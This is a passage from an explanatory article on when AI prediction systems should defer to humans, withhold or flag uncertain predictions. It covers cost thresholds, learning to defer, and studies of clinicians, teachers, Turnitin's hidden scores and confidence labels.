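The last column matters most for choosing a threshold, because its figures are the ones to compare with R / E + h. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the general result behind this comparison, also Chow's, that the slope of the curve trading errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. The first referrals therefore remove the most errors. Among the 15% of students with the lowest-confidence predictions, nearly half the predictions are wrong. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% confidence sends another 17% of students to an adviser, but only about one in seven of their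 predictions is wrong.

The error rate among all accepted predictions is easy to confuse with the chance that a single prediction is wrong. A university that wants at most about 10% of its accepted predictions to be wrong can use a confidence threshold near 70%, because the very confident predictions bring the average error rate down. A university that wants to review every student whose prediction has more than a 10% chance of being wrong needs a threshold of 90%, and would have to review 64% of its students.

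Gautam and Katuwal Chhetri first chose the threshold with the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and sensitivity. That threshold, 95% confidence, left nearly three-quarters of students without a prediction, so they rejected it as impractical and settled on 80%. Wrong predictions then fell from 1,297 to 252, but only because the model withheld predictions for about 3,080 students. About a third of the withheld predictions were wrong, and an adviser would still have to work out which.

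Their band was also centred on 50%, and it reduced false alarms by 87%, from 577 to 75, but missed students by only 75%, from 720 to 177. If missing a student is the more serious mistake, as in the alert example, a band that extended further down would make better use of advisers' time.

The curve comes from past records, and no adviser reviewed any students. The paper is inconsistent about whether a higher threshold is stricter, though its main table is consistent with the error counts. A curve for the third week of a course would probably be worse, since the model relied heavily on assessment marks and online activity.

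Curves also differ between tasks. Here the least confident fifth of predictions were wrong roughly three times as often as the rest. In Mitton and colleagues' knowledge-tracing test, where the model predicted single answers, the ratio was about 1.5. The same amount of teacher time would catch far fewer mistakes there, so a school should not reuse a threshold set for a different kind of prediction.

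### When reviewers have limited time

A cost rule can require more reviews than anyone has time for, as the Open University figures show. A school that can't quantify the harm of its mistakes also needs another way to set the threshold. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a study of calculus quizzes, calls deciding when to involve a human a key bottleneck and reports no systematic method for doing so.

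Two alternatives to a cost rule are common. A school can set the share of cases that go to humans, such as the least confident tenth, which is how Texas chose the threshold for its state tests. Or it can set the error rate it will tolerate among accepted cases and refer as few cases to humans as that limit allows. Franc and colleagues prove that, when the true probabilities are known, both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which is to accept a case if its chance of error is below a cut-off. The methods differ only in how they find the cut-off.

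A school can set the threshold by choosing what share of answers to refer to humans or what error rate to tolerate in the rest. On an ordinary exam, both methods may give the same threshold. Suppose the system marks 1,000 answers, 900 with 95% confidence and 100 with 70%, and its confidence scores are well calibrated. Referring the least confident tenth sends the 100 uncertain answers to humans and leaves about 45 wrong marks among the other 900, or 5%. A school that tolerates 5% errors would refer the same 100 answers.

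The next exam is harder, and the system's confidence drops. It marks 400 answers with 95% confidence, 500 with 85% and 100 with 50%.

| | Answers referred | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exam, either method | 100 | 5% |
| Hard exam, least confident tenth | 100 | 10.6% |
| Hard exam, at most 5% errors | 600 | 5% |

With a fixed share, the markers' workload stays the same and the error rate doubles without anyone noticing. With a fixed error rate, the accepted marks are as accurate as before, but at three minutes per answer the markers need 30 hours instead of 5. If the school has only 5 hours, it must delay the results, find more markers or accept more errors. It is better to decide this before the exam than to leave it to the software's default setting.

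A fixed share keeps the workload steady only if the school ranks the answers from the current exam. To give results immediately, it would have to estimate the cut-off from earlier answers, a step that *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls coverage-calibration. If confidence scores later drop, more than a tenth of the answers may fall below the cut-off.

The example also assumes that confidence drops when accuracy does. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested a system that accepts a language model's marks above a confidence threshold and learns from human corrections to the rest. They measured agreement with human marks using quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and larger disagreements count for more. On one batch of engineering answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the share of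 marks accepted from 90% to 45% and raised agreement on the accepted marks from 0.67 to 0.84.

Results were less stable on school science questions that the model had not seen in training. Between one batch and the next, the share of answers the system accepted (its coverage) rose from 36% to 43%, while agreement on the marks it gave them fell from 0.76 to 0.41. The four science batches held only 733 answers, so chance may explain part of the fall. Still, setting the threshold by a fixed share or a tolerated error rate would not protect pupils from such a drop, because both methods rely on the confidence scores.

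A smaller problem arises when many cases are tied exactly at the cut-off. Franc and colleagues show that the best rule then accepts a random share of them. This would help with language models' self-consistency scores, most of which are tied. A school with time to spare could review a random sample of the tied answers, although it would find errors no more often than they occur among the tied answers as a whole.

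For pupil alerts, limiting the number of reviews simplifies the calculation, because the school no longer needs to estimate the burden of each check. *MOBA* (2019) credits this approach to the computer scientist Pietraszek and notes that it still requires the relative harm of the two mistakes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that even this relative harm is usually unknown in practice. If the school rates the harm of a missed pupil at 10 and that of a false alarm at 2, it should first check the pupils closest to a 17% risk, where a check reduces expected harm the most. A ranking by confidence would start with those closest to 50%, using the limited time on pupils for whom an alert is already a reasonable choice.

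### Learning to defer

So far, h has been one number for every case, but a marker may be excellent at judging unusual arguments and poor at reading bad handwriting. Suppose that a model is 60% confident in its marks for two answers. The first makes an unusual argument, and the marker would be right 95% of the time, so it should go to the marker. The second is in bad handwriting, and the marker would be right 55% of the time, so the school should keep the model's mark. A threshold on the model's confidence can't separate the two answers, because the model is equally confident about both.

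*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the decision to hold back depends on the human's accuracy as well as the model's. In its medical example, a model that often misses melanomas without pigment should still make the prediction if the doctor is even worse at spotting them.

The method changes what training tries to minimise. For each case, s is 1 if the human decides and 0 if the model does. Training then minimises the total of

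(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss

over all the cases, where the loss measures how wrong a decision was. If the human's loss is the same on every case, this becomes ordinary rejection with a fixed cost. Otherwise, the system learns to keep the cases where the human is weak.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that when consulting the human is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the model. If review has a cost, the rule is the earlier formula, p > R / E + h, except that h now depends on the case. To train the system, they add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and reward choosing it on examples that the human got right. Training can then focus on the cases the human finds difficult instead of on making the model accurate on every case.

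In one experiment, a system sorted small photographs into ten categories with help from a simulated annotator. The annotator, which was based on real people's labels, was right 95.2% of the time overall, but only 91.0% on cats compared with 97.8% on horses. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time. A simpler method, which trained the model separately and then compared its confidence with the annotator's, reached 95.1%. The combined system was only about one percentage point more accurate than the annotator alone, but the model classified roughly half of the photographs.

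Training the two together does not always help this much. Mozannar and Sontag tested both methods on offensive tweets, with a simulated expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, and the results were nearly the same (92.9% and 92.4%). Joint training helped most when training data was scarce, because the simpler method requires training two models.

Madras and colleagues simulated a less consistent human decision-maker, using records of American defendants to predict who would reoffend. They randomly reversed 30% of its decisions about younger people, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The deferring system sent it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. However, the decision-maker also had data on whether each person had gone on to commit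 a violent offence, which gave it part of the answer. No judge has that information in advance, so the experiment shows that the method can adapt to a known weakness but not how much a court would gain.

### Whether the human's errors are known and stable

Learning to defer needs a record of how the human decides, and its basic form assumes that the human will keep deciding the same way. Madras and colleagues describe the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box". Schools may find it hard to meet either condition.

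To estimate a marker's accuracy, a school needs answers for which it knows both the marker's judgement and the right mark. If a marker was right on 27 of 30 such answers, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. That is too wide for the school to choose between a marker and a model whose accuracies differ by a few points, and splitting the 30 answers by type of question makes it wider still. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. The pooled data would be enough to show that markers commonly have difficulty with handwriting, but not that a particular marker reads it well.

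Markers change too. They get tired, gain experience and leave, and exam boards change their marking schemes. The system also changes which answers markers see, because it keeps the easy ones and refers the difficult ones. Suppose that markers get 4% of all answers wrong but 15% of the ones the system refers. If the board is willing to do up to ten reviews to prevent one mistake, it should refer answers below 75% confidence. Using the 4% figure would raise that threshold to 86% and send markers many answers on which review prevents too few mistakes to justify the work.

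Researchers have started to relax these assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who are not always the same, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for handling missing expert judgements and controlling how much work each expert gets. But the best-known experiments all used simulated humans. Raikote and colleagues, who used an ordinary threshold, also simulated their teachers' corrections. They copied the true grades, which amounts to assuming that h is zero.

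For most schools, a single threshold with a realistic value of h is therefore a safer starting point than learning to defer. A school can estimate h by having a second marker independently mark a random sample of the referred answers, with a third settling any disagreements. It should repeat the estimate when the markers or the type of exam change.

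## Withholding the prediction

When the tool's confidence in its prediction for Dana falls below the threshold, the simplest fallback is to hide the prediction. Her teacher still decides what help she gets, but without the tool's estimate. The teacher's next step may depend on what the tool shows instead.

### Silence, announced gaps and partial withholding

A silent system withholds the prediction without notifying the teacher. If the Monday list names only the pupils who are likely to fail, it leaves out Dana, whose prediction was withheld, along with every pupil confidently predicted to pass. Her teacher can't tell why Dana is missing and may assume that she is doing fine.

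If the tool shows that it has withheld a prediction, Dana's name stays on the list with a note that there is no prediction for her this week. Galici and colleagues, who surveyed instructors about high-confidence errors, propose an empty state like this in place of risky predictions.

A tool that makes several predictions about the same person can withhold some and show the rest. Suppose the school's tool also predicts attendance and English results. It could show that Dana will probably attend regularly and pass English, but leave maths blank. Seeing two reassuring predictions beside the blank might make her teacher less worried about maths, even though neither prediction is about maths.

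### The argument for withholding

The case for hiding uncertain predictions rests on three premises:

- Predictions with low confidence are often wrong.
- Automation bias leads people to follow wrong predictions.
- Without a prediction, people decide as well as they would if the tool did not exist.

Researchers have often assumed, without testing it, that when a system withholds a prediction, people decide as they would have without the system. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier studies estimated the benefit of withholding by simulation. Those studies combined decisions that people had made alone with the AI's predictions for the same cases.

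Suppose a school simulates its tool this way for 100 pupils. The tool shows 80 predictions, of which 90% are right, and the teachers follow them all. For the other 20 pupils, the simulation uses judgements that teachers made before the tool arrived, which were right 70% of the time. That gives 72 + 14 = 86 right decisions. But if seeing a gap lowers the teachers' accuracy on those 20 pupils to 50%, the real total is 82. The simulation would miss this drop, because the teachers had never seen a gap when they made those judgements.

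### Volunteers and camera-trap pictures

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, ran an early experiment on withholding predictions, using photographs from the Serengeti. About seven in ten pictures from the motion-triggered cameras there are empty because wind or heat set off the camera. An AI sorted the pictures by whether they contained an animal, and deferred to a human when its score fell within an uncertain range. It deferred on about 1% of pictures. Its best guess was right only 58% of the time on those pictures, compared with 98% on the rest.

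The researchers recruited 198 people online, trained them briefly, and showed each of them 80 of the deferred pictures. They chose the 80 so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
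|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Note that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The two approximate figures follow from averages in the paper.) People were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Showing them the prediction lowered their accuracy whether or not they were told about the deferral.

Showing the prediction without the note did harm because it cut people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9% (worse than guessing), on pictures that the AI had labelled wrongly, but raised it by only 5.1 points on pictures that it had labelled correctly. Bondi and colleagues explain this by an overlap between the pictures that are difficult for people and those that are difficult for the AI. When the AI was right, about 70% of people's unaided answers already matched its label, so few were left to improve.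 When it was wrong, only 45% matched, so more correct answers could be changed to wrong ones. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure of their own answer.

The reason the note helped is less clear. Bondi and colleagues believe that people expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each picture.

The experiment also had no group that worked without any AI. Everyone saw all four kinds of message in the same session, and nobody was told that the AI had deferred on every picture. People may therefore have assumed that the AI had not deferred on a picture with no message, and may have looked at it less carefully. The gain of 3.5 points is good evidence that telling people about a deferral works better than not telling them, but weaker evidence that people who are told do as well as people working without AI. Bondi and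 colleagues doubted that the results would carry over to other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

### Clinicians and "the model defers to you"

Jabbour and colleagues tested withholding predictions with 259 clinicians in nine US states, most of them hospital doctors and the rest physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each judged nine written cases based on real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes of the condition are pneumonia, heart failure and the lung disease COPD. A patient can have any combination of these, so the clinicians judged each cause separately. They then chose treatments.

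Clinicians saw the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI model gave each of the three causes a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the system replaced scores that were likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you". The patient's other scores stayed visible.

The table covers only the judgements for which the AI's prediction was unreliable. It gives unnecessary treatments as a share of patients without the condition, and missed treatments as a share of patients with it.

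| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnoses right | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

The second premise, that people follow wrong predictions, is well supported here. Clinicians who saw unreliable scores made much worse decisions than they had made alone.

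Withholding bad predictions brought clinicians back to the level they reached alone on some measures but not others. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 53% when they saw the bad predictions to 62% when those were withheld, close to the 63% they reached without AI. (The paper's summary gives these figures as 56%, 64% and 66%.) The similar averages hide a change in the type of error, because clinicians made fewer false diagnoses than they had alone but missed more real ones. In treatment decisions, withholding returned unnecessary treatments to their level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the bad predictions.

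The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% and the rise in missed diagnoses were not and could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues chose their sample size to detect changes in diagnostic accuracy, the measure on which withholding looks best.

The paper offers three possible explanations. Clinicians may have read the gap as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. They may have focused on the causes whose scores they could see, because those came to mind more easily. The message may also have made the case seem harder and led them to think more slowly and deliberately, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate cases with a gap as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

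Slower thinking is the least convincing of these explanations, since it should produce more errors of every kind, and false diagnoses fell. Reading the gap as "no" explains both the missed conditions and the fall in false diagnoses. This misreading is troubling because the clinicians had been warned. Before seeing any gaps, they had to answer a question about what a deferral meant. The correct answer was that the withheld prediction could be positive or negative and that they should judge for themselves.

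Familiarity with AI tools may help more than a warning. Among the 78 clinicians who already used AI at work, missed treatments rose from 35% when they worked alone to 37% when the system withheld its prediction. Among the other clinicians, the rate rose from 30% to 43%. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more doctors, so the result is only a reason for further study.

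Withholding some predictions could also affect how people treat the rest, for example by making them seem more carefully checked. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) therefore argues for studying the whole experience of using a system that sometimes withholds predictions. In Jabbour and colleagues' data, the effect on how people used the remaining predictions looks small. Where the AI's predictions were reliable, 83% of treatment decisions were right in the group that had other predictions withheld, compared with 81% in the group that saw every prediction.

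### Why the two experiments differ

Bondi and colleagues found that telling people a prediction had been withheld helped them, while Jabbour and colleagues found that it led clinicians to miss conditions. The findings differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Bondi's volunteers did better when they were told than when the prediction was missing without explanation, whereas Jabbour's clinicians were compared with their own earlier work without AI, so both results could be true of the same system.

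A volunteer also saw only one picture with one question, so no other result could distract from the note. A clinician, by contrast, might see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and no score for pneumonia. The clinician could then easily attribute the patient's breathlessness to heart failure and stop looking for another cause.

Bondi and colleagues also based their main comparisons on overall accuracy. Jabbour's diagnostic results would look like a success on that measure too. A school testing an early warning system would need to count missed cases and false alarms separately, because a tendency towards "no" shows up only in the separate counts.

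In Jabbour's comparison with unaided work, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the change. This problem does not affect the comparison between clinicians who saw the unreliable scores and those who saw gaps in their place, because they were randomly assigned to these groups. The study was also an online survey that took about 20 minutes, with no real patients at risk, and it tested only one wording. A message such as "pneumonia has not been ruled out" might produce fewer missed cases.

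### How often a hidden prediction has to be wrong

Jabbour and colleagues knew the right diagnoses when they chose which predictions to withhold. They picked by hand 28 of the model's 135 predictions, on which its average accuracy was only 10%. This let them study how people react to a withheld prediction without also testing a method for choosing which ones to withhold. But no confidence score separates right predictions from wrong ones that cleanly. In the Open University and Eedi tests, roughly 60% or more of the withheld predictions were right.

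Hiding a right prediction has a cost, because right predictions help people. In Jabbour's study, clinicians got 80% of diagnoses right without AI and 86% right when they saw a reliable prediction. So hiding a reliable prediction would lose about 6 points of accuracy, while hiding an unreliable one gained 9 (from 53% to 62%). If w is the share of hidden predictions that are wrong, hiding them improves diagnosis when

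9w > 6(1 − w), or w > 40%.

The same calculation for treatment decisions gives a break-even error rate between 50% and 58%. For Bondi's volunteers, who gained 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong, the break-even error rate is 37%.

These estimates are crude. The cases with reliable predictions were easier to begin with, and the calculation assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that clinicians do as well when a good prediction is withheld as when they work alone. Still, the estimates suggest that predictions that are often wrong can be worth showing, and that a tool should withhold only its least reliable ones. At the Open University, hiding only the predictions below 60% confidence might improve decisions, since nearly half of them were wrong. Hiding all those below 80%, of which only a third were wrong, could easily do more harm than good, unless the advisers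 knew a good deal about the students that the model did not.

A better rule would compare the prediction's likely accuracy with that of the person deciding. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen (2023) in which participants predicted what defendants would do if released before trial. After participants made their own estimate, the system showed the algorithm's score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate. This led to better predictions than always showing the score.

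Asking for an estimate first also means that a missing score can't influence the person's initial judgement. It could still mislead people afterwards if they take it as approval of their answer. The same paper describes work by Ma and colleagues (2023), who estimated how likely a person was to be right about each case. When the person looked more reliable than the AI, the researchers' system either showed the AI's explanation without its recommendation or withheld the recommendation until the person had judged the case independently.

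Dana's school could do this most easily by asking teachers, before they open the Monday list, which pupils they are worried about. This takes a few minutes a week and gives the school a record of how good the teachers' own judgement is.

### How COMPOSER detects unfamiliar records

A system can also withhold a prediction for reasons other than low confidence. COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, does so when a patient's record is too unlike those it was trained on. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed the model with data from intensive care units and emergency departments in two American hospital systems, and described it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021).

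Every hour, COMPOSER takes a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and details such as age, and a neural network condenses them into a short list of numbers. COMPOSER then compares this list with two reference sets of hours from past patients, one labelled septic and the other non-septic. The developers chose these hours partly to avoid ones with too much missing data or badly wrong predictions.

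In this conformal prediction check, the software measures for each reference set how different the new record is from the examples in the set, and how different each example is from the others. It then calculates

p = share of the reference examples that are at least as unusual as the new record.

Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples, and 20 of the septic examples and 300 of the non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new record. Then p is 0.02 for the septic set and 0.30 for the non-septic set. COMPOSER requires only one value above 0.05, so this record passes and a second network calculates the risk of sepsis. If both values were 0.05 or lower, COMPOSER would label the hour "indeterminate" and give no prediction.

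The check assesses how unusual a patient's record is, not how high the risk is, so a patient with an ordinary record and a middling risk of sepsis still gets a score. The system may withhold the score if most of the laboratory results are missing or a value was entered wrongly. In a school, a similar check might catch a mark of 14 out of 20 that was read as 14%, if marks that low are rare among pupils with similarly good homework.

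COMPOSER withheld its prediction far more often than the 0.05 cut-off might suggest, perhaps because the reference sets contained unusually complete records. It did so mostly where there was no sepsis to find:

| | Non-septic hours withheld | Septic hours withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 25–28% | 12–14% |
| Emergency departments | 14–16% | 7–10% |

COMPOSER withholds its predictions for a tenth of the septic hours, but the risk is limited because it makes a new prediction every hour. A record that fails the check at 3 o'clock may pass at 4. Across the study's six patient groups, a median of 1.1% of septic patients had predictions withheld for all their septic hours. Weekly predictions give Dana's school some of the same protection, because her record will look less unusual by the end of term. Exam marking lacks this protection because there is no second attempt at a mark.

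At the second hospital system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network that used the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency departments, the false alarm rate was 78% lower. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to withholding predictions, but COMPOSER, unlike the plain network, also gives less weight to old measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding.

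The 85% reduction in false alarms is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that precision in intensive care rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. Both models used thresholds set for 80% sensitivity on the development data, so a reduction that large should have raised precision sharply. The two comparisons may not have been calculated on the same basis.

Shashikumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their design leaves unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by how much data is missing and how high the risk score would have been, so that the system could, for example, recommend further laboratory tests. They also suggest tracking the weekly share of indeterminate cases, because a sudden rise would be a sign that the model no longer suits the hospital's patients.

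### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER in its two emergency departments in December 2022. If a patient's score passed the threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already in progress, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

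Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. They had no control group, so they used a statistical model of the earlier months to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER, adjusting for season, patient numbers, age, severity of illness and other factors.

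After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. The statistical model had predicted 11.4%, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference was 22 deaths over the five months. Staff completed the recommended set of early tests and treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%, and organ damage over the first three days was slightly lower. COMPOSER generated about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses answered more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and closed only about 6% without an answer.

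These results are encouraging, but the estimate of lives saved depends heavily on the statistical model. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% before the launch. The other 1.1 points of the estimated reduction come from the prediction that deaths would have risen without COMPOSER. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues also did not study patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need.

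The study is even less informative about withholding, because neither department used a version of COMPOSER without the check. The launch also came with six months of preparation, training for nurses and a trial period in which doctors reviewed the predictions before anyone acted on them, any of which could have improved care.

Alerts appeared only when the score was above the threshold, so an indeterminate hour probably looked the same to a nurse as a low-risk one. The departments therefore seem to have used silent withholding. This is easier to defend in an emergency department, where staff examine every patient anyway, than in a school, where a teacher might use the list to decide which pupils to look at.

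### Turnitin's hidden low scores

Many teachers already work with software that withholds some of its results. Turnitin, which universities and schools use to check for plagiarism, added a detector in April 2023 that reports the percentage of a submission's text it classifies as AI-written. A score of 15% on a 1,000-word essay means that the detector classified about 150 words as AI-written, not that there is a 15% chance AI wrote the essay.

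At first, Turnitin showed teachers every score from its AI detector. Within weeks, it found that false positives were more common at low scores, and it put an asterisk beside scores under 20%, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Just under a tenth of the 38.5 million submissions in the detector's first six weeks scored 20% or more.

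Turnitin used to flag low AI-writing scores with an asterisk but still show the number. It began withholding the number on 8 July 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide for staff. Scores from 1% to 19% now appear only as "*%", and the report no longer highlights the suspect passages. Turnitin explains in its guide *AI writing detection in the classic report view* that results in this range are less reliable and that hiding the details reduces misinterpretation.

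The asterisk shows that a score has been withheld, but it reveals more than the message "the model defers to you" did, because Turnitin still displays a score of 0% as 0%. A teacher who sees an asterisk knows that the detector found something, but not how much or where. Some teachers will take the asterisk to mean that there is nothing to act on. Others may become suspicious of a student but have no highlighted passage to check, which leaves the student with nothing specific to rebut. Showing the same symbol for every score from 0% to 19% would avoid this, but teachers would no longer know when the detector had found nothing.

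The rule also treats essays just above and just below the cut-off very differently, although the detector's evidence about them is almost the same. An essay at 19% gets an asterisk and no highlights, while one at 20% gets a number and highlighted text. A student who pasted in a paragraph from a chatbot may score 15% and go unnoticed, while a student who wrote every word may score 25% and still face questions.

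Even so, hiding low scores makes more sense for Turnitin than it would for Dana's school. Teachers who read Turnitin's asterisk as "no", as the clinicians in Jabbour's study seem to have read withheld predictions, usually don't accuse a student on weak evidence, but if Dana's teacher reads a blank that way, a pupil who may be failing gets no help.

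## Showing the prediction with a warning

A predicted 55% risk of failing is uncertain but still informative. If 20% of pupils at Dana's school fail maths, a pupil with her record is nearly three times as likely to fail as the average pupil. Flagging the prediction instead of withholding it preserves that information.

### The case for flagging

Flagging makes most sense when the teacher knows something the model does not. Suppose Dana's teacher learns that Dana covered this term's material at her old school, and that pupils who pass are three times as likely to have done so as pupils who fail. A 55% risk means odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22. Dividing by 3 gives odds of 0.41, or a risk of 29%. Without the tool, the teacher would start from the school's 20%, or odds of 0.25, and the same division would give a risk of 8%. With the losses used earlier to set alert thresholds, a 29% risk justifies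 a check but an 8% risk does not.

The calculation treats the prediction and the teacher's knowledge as separate evidence. If reading "55%" first makes the teacher remember mostly Dana's bad lessons, she counts the prediction twice.

In *How Close are Predictive Models to Teachers in Detecting Learners at Risk?* (2023), Galici, Käser and colleagues compared teachers' judgements with a model's. They trained a neural network on students' online activity in a real flipped course, then recruited 60 university teachers, who completed more than 360 tasks in total. In each task, a teacher looked at charts of four indicators for one student and estimated how likely that student was to fail. The researchers chose students to cover different combinations of model confidence and accuracy.

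Teachers and the model made similar predictions about students who failed, but differed more on students who passed. False alarms all concern students who pass, so a second opinion may help more with them than with failing students who are missed. The teachers' confidence also matched their accuracy better than the model's did. This helps with flagging, because a teacher who knows when she is unsure can give the model's prediction more weight in those cases.

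However, the study offers only indirect support. The teachers had never met the students, so it did not test whether knowing a student helps. They also did not see flagged predictions or decide how to act on them. Because the researchers chose students partly based on the model's mistakes, its confidence may look less reliable here than it would in an ordinary class.

### One grade in six formats

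Suppose a system marks a science answer out of 3. The question asks why ice floats, and the pupil writes that "the bits inside spread out when it freezes, so it's lighter". The system puts the chance that the right mark is 2 at 55%, with 35% for a mark of 3 and 10% for a mark of 1. Its warning could take any of these forms:

| Format | What the teacher sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 2 out of 3 (55% confidence) |
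| Frequency | 2 out of 3. About 55 in 100 marks like this one are right. |
| Label | 2 out of 3. Confidence: low |
| Hedged sentence | I'm not sure, but this looks like 2 out of 3. |
| Set of possible answers | 2 or 3 out of 3 |
| Marked words (bold here, usually shaded) | 2 out of 3. The pupil describes **particles** spreading out but does **not** explain density. |

People disagree about what a percentage means, even though it looks precise. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues) notes that some studies treat 75% as high confidence and others as medium. A frequency may be easier to use. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and others in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on the model.

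The set in the table has a 90% chance of containing the right mark, and it shows the marker which two marks to choose between. The equivalent for a numerical forecast is a range. Rollwagen's team gave nurses and shift planners forecasts of staffing needs with 95% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The users often misread the ranges and became less confident in their decisions. A school that displays "predicted exam mark: 48, range 35 to 61" could have the same problem.

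Small changes in the wording of a hedge can also affect how much people rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

Any of these formats may also change people's confidence in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which that confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. A "low confidence" label beside Dana's name could therefore make her teacher doubt something the teacher knows well, although the label describes only the tool's prediction.

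### What a wrong label costs

Fregosi and colleagues tested confidence labels with 184 people, who each solved 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right half the time.

When the label matched the advice (high for right, low for wrong), seeing the advice with its label raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Every piece of advice carried a label, so the experiment shows the harm of a wrong label but not whether having labels is better than having none.

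People who started with a wrong answer usually rejected correct advice labelled "low" and usually accepted correct advice labelled "high". This is a serious drawback of flagging, because many low-confidence predictions are right (about two-thirds in the Open University data).

### Pensieve Grader's confidence settings

Pensieve Grader is a commercial system that uses language models to transcribe and mark handwritten university work. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pensieve Grader*, who work for the company, report that it has graded more than 300,000 responses at over 20 institutions. It labels each grade as high, medium or low confidence, and instructors can choose how it treats each level. They can

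- show or hide the AI's grade
- show or hide its transcription of the student's handwriting
- require a person to confirm the grade.

An instructor could accept high-confidence grades, require confirmation of medium ones and hide low ones so that the marker grades those answers without seeing the AI's grade. Yang and colleagues suggest that instructors might rely entirely on the AI for homework but review the less confident grades in an exam. The transcription has its own confidence label, high or low, which matters because the system could misread a digit and then give a high-confidence grade to an answer the student didn't write.

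The high-confidence grades were 95.4% accurate, ranging from 93.5% in mathematics to 97.5% in chemistry. Yang and colleagues give no accuracy for the medium- and low-confidence grades, so an instructor deciding whether to hide them can't tell if that would mostly remove wrong grades or correct ones.

The company's estimate that the system cuts grading time by 65% on average is also generous. Its formula counts no time for correct high-confidence grades. But if 700 of 1,000 grades have high confidence, about 32 of those are wrong, and they carry the same label as the other 668. An instructor who wants to find the wrong grades has to check correct ones too.

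### Marking a word, a step or the whole answer

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some more reliable than others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show users where an answer is uncertain. The 192 participants who passed screening and attention checks were American adults who had used language models and did not have medical jobs. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

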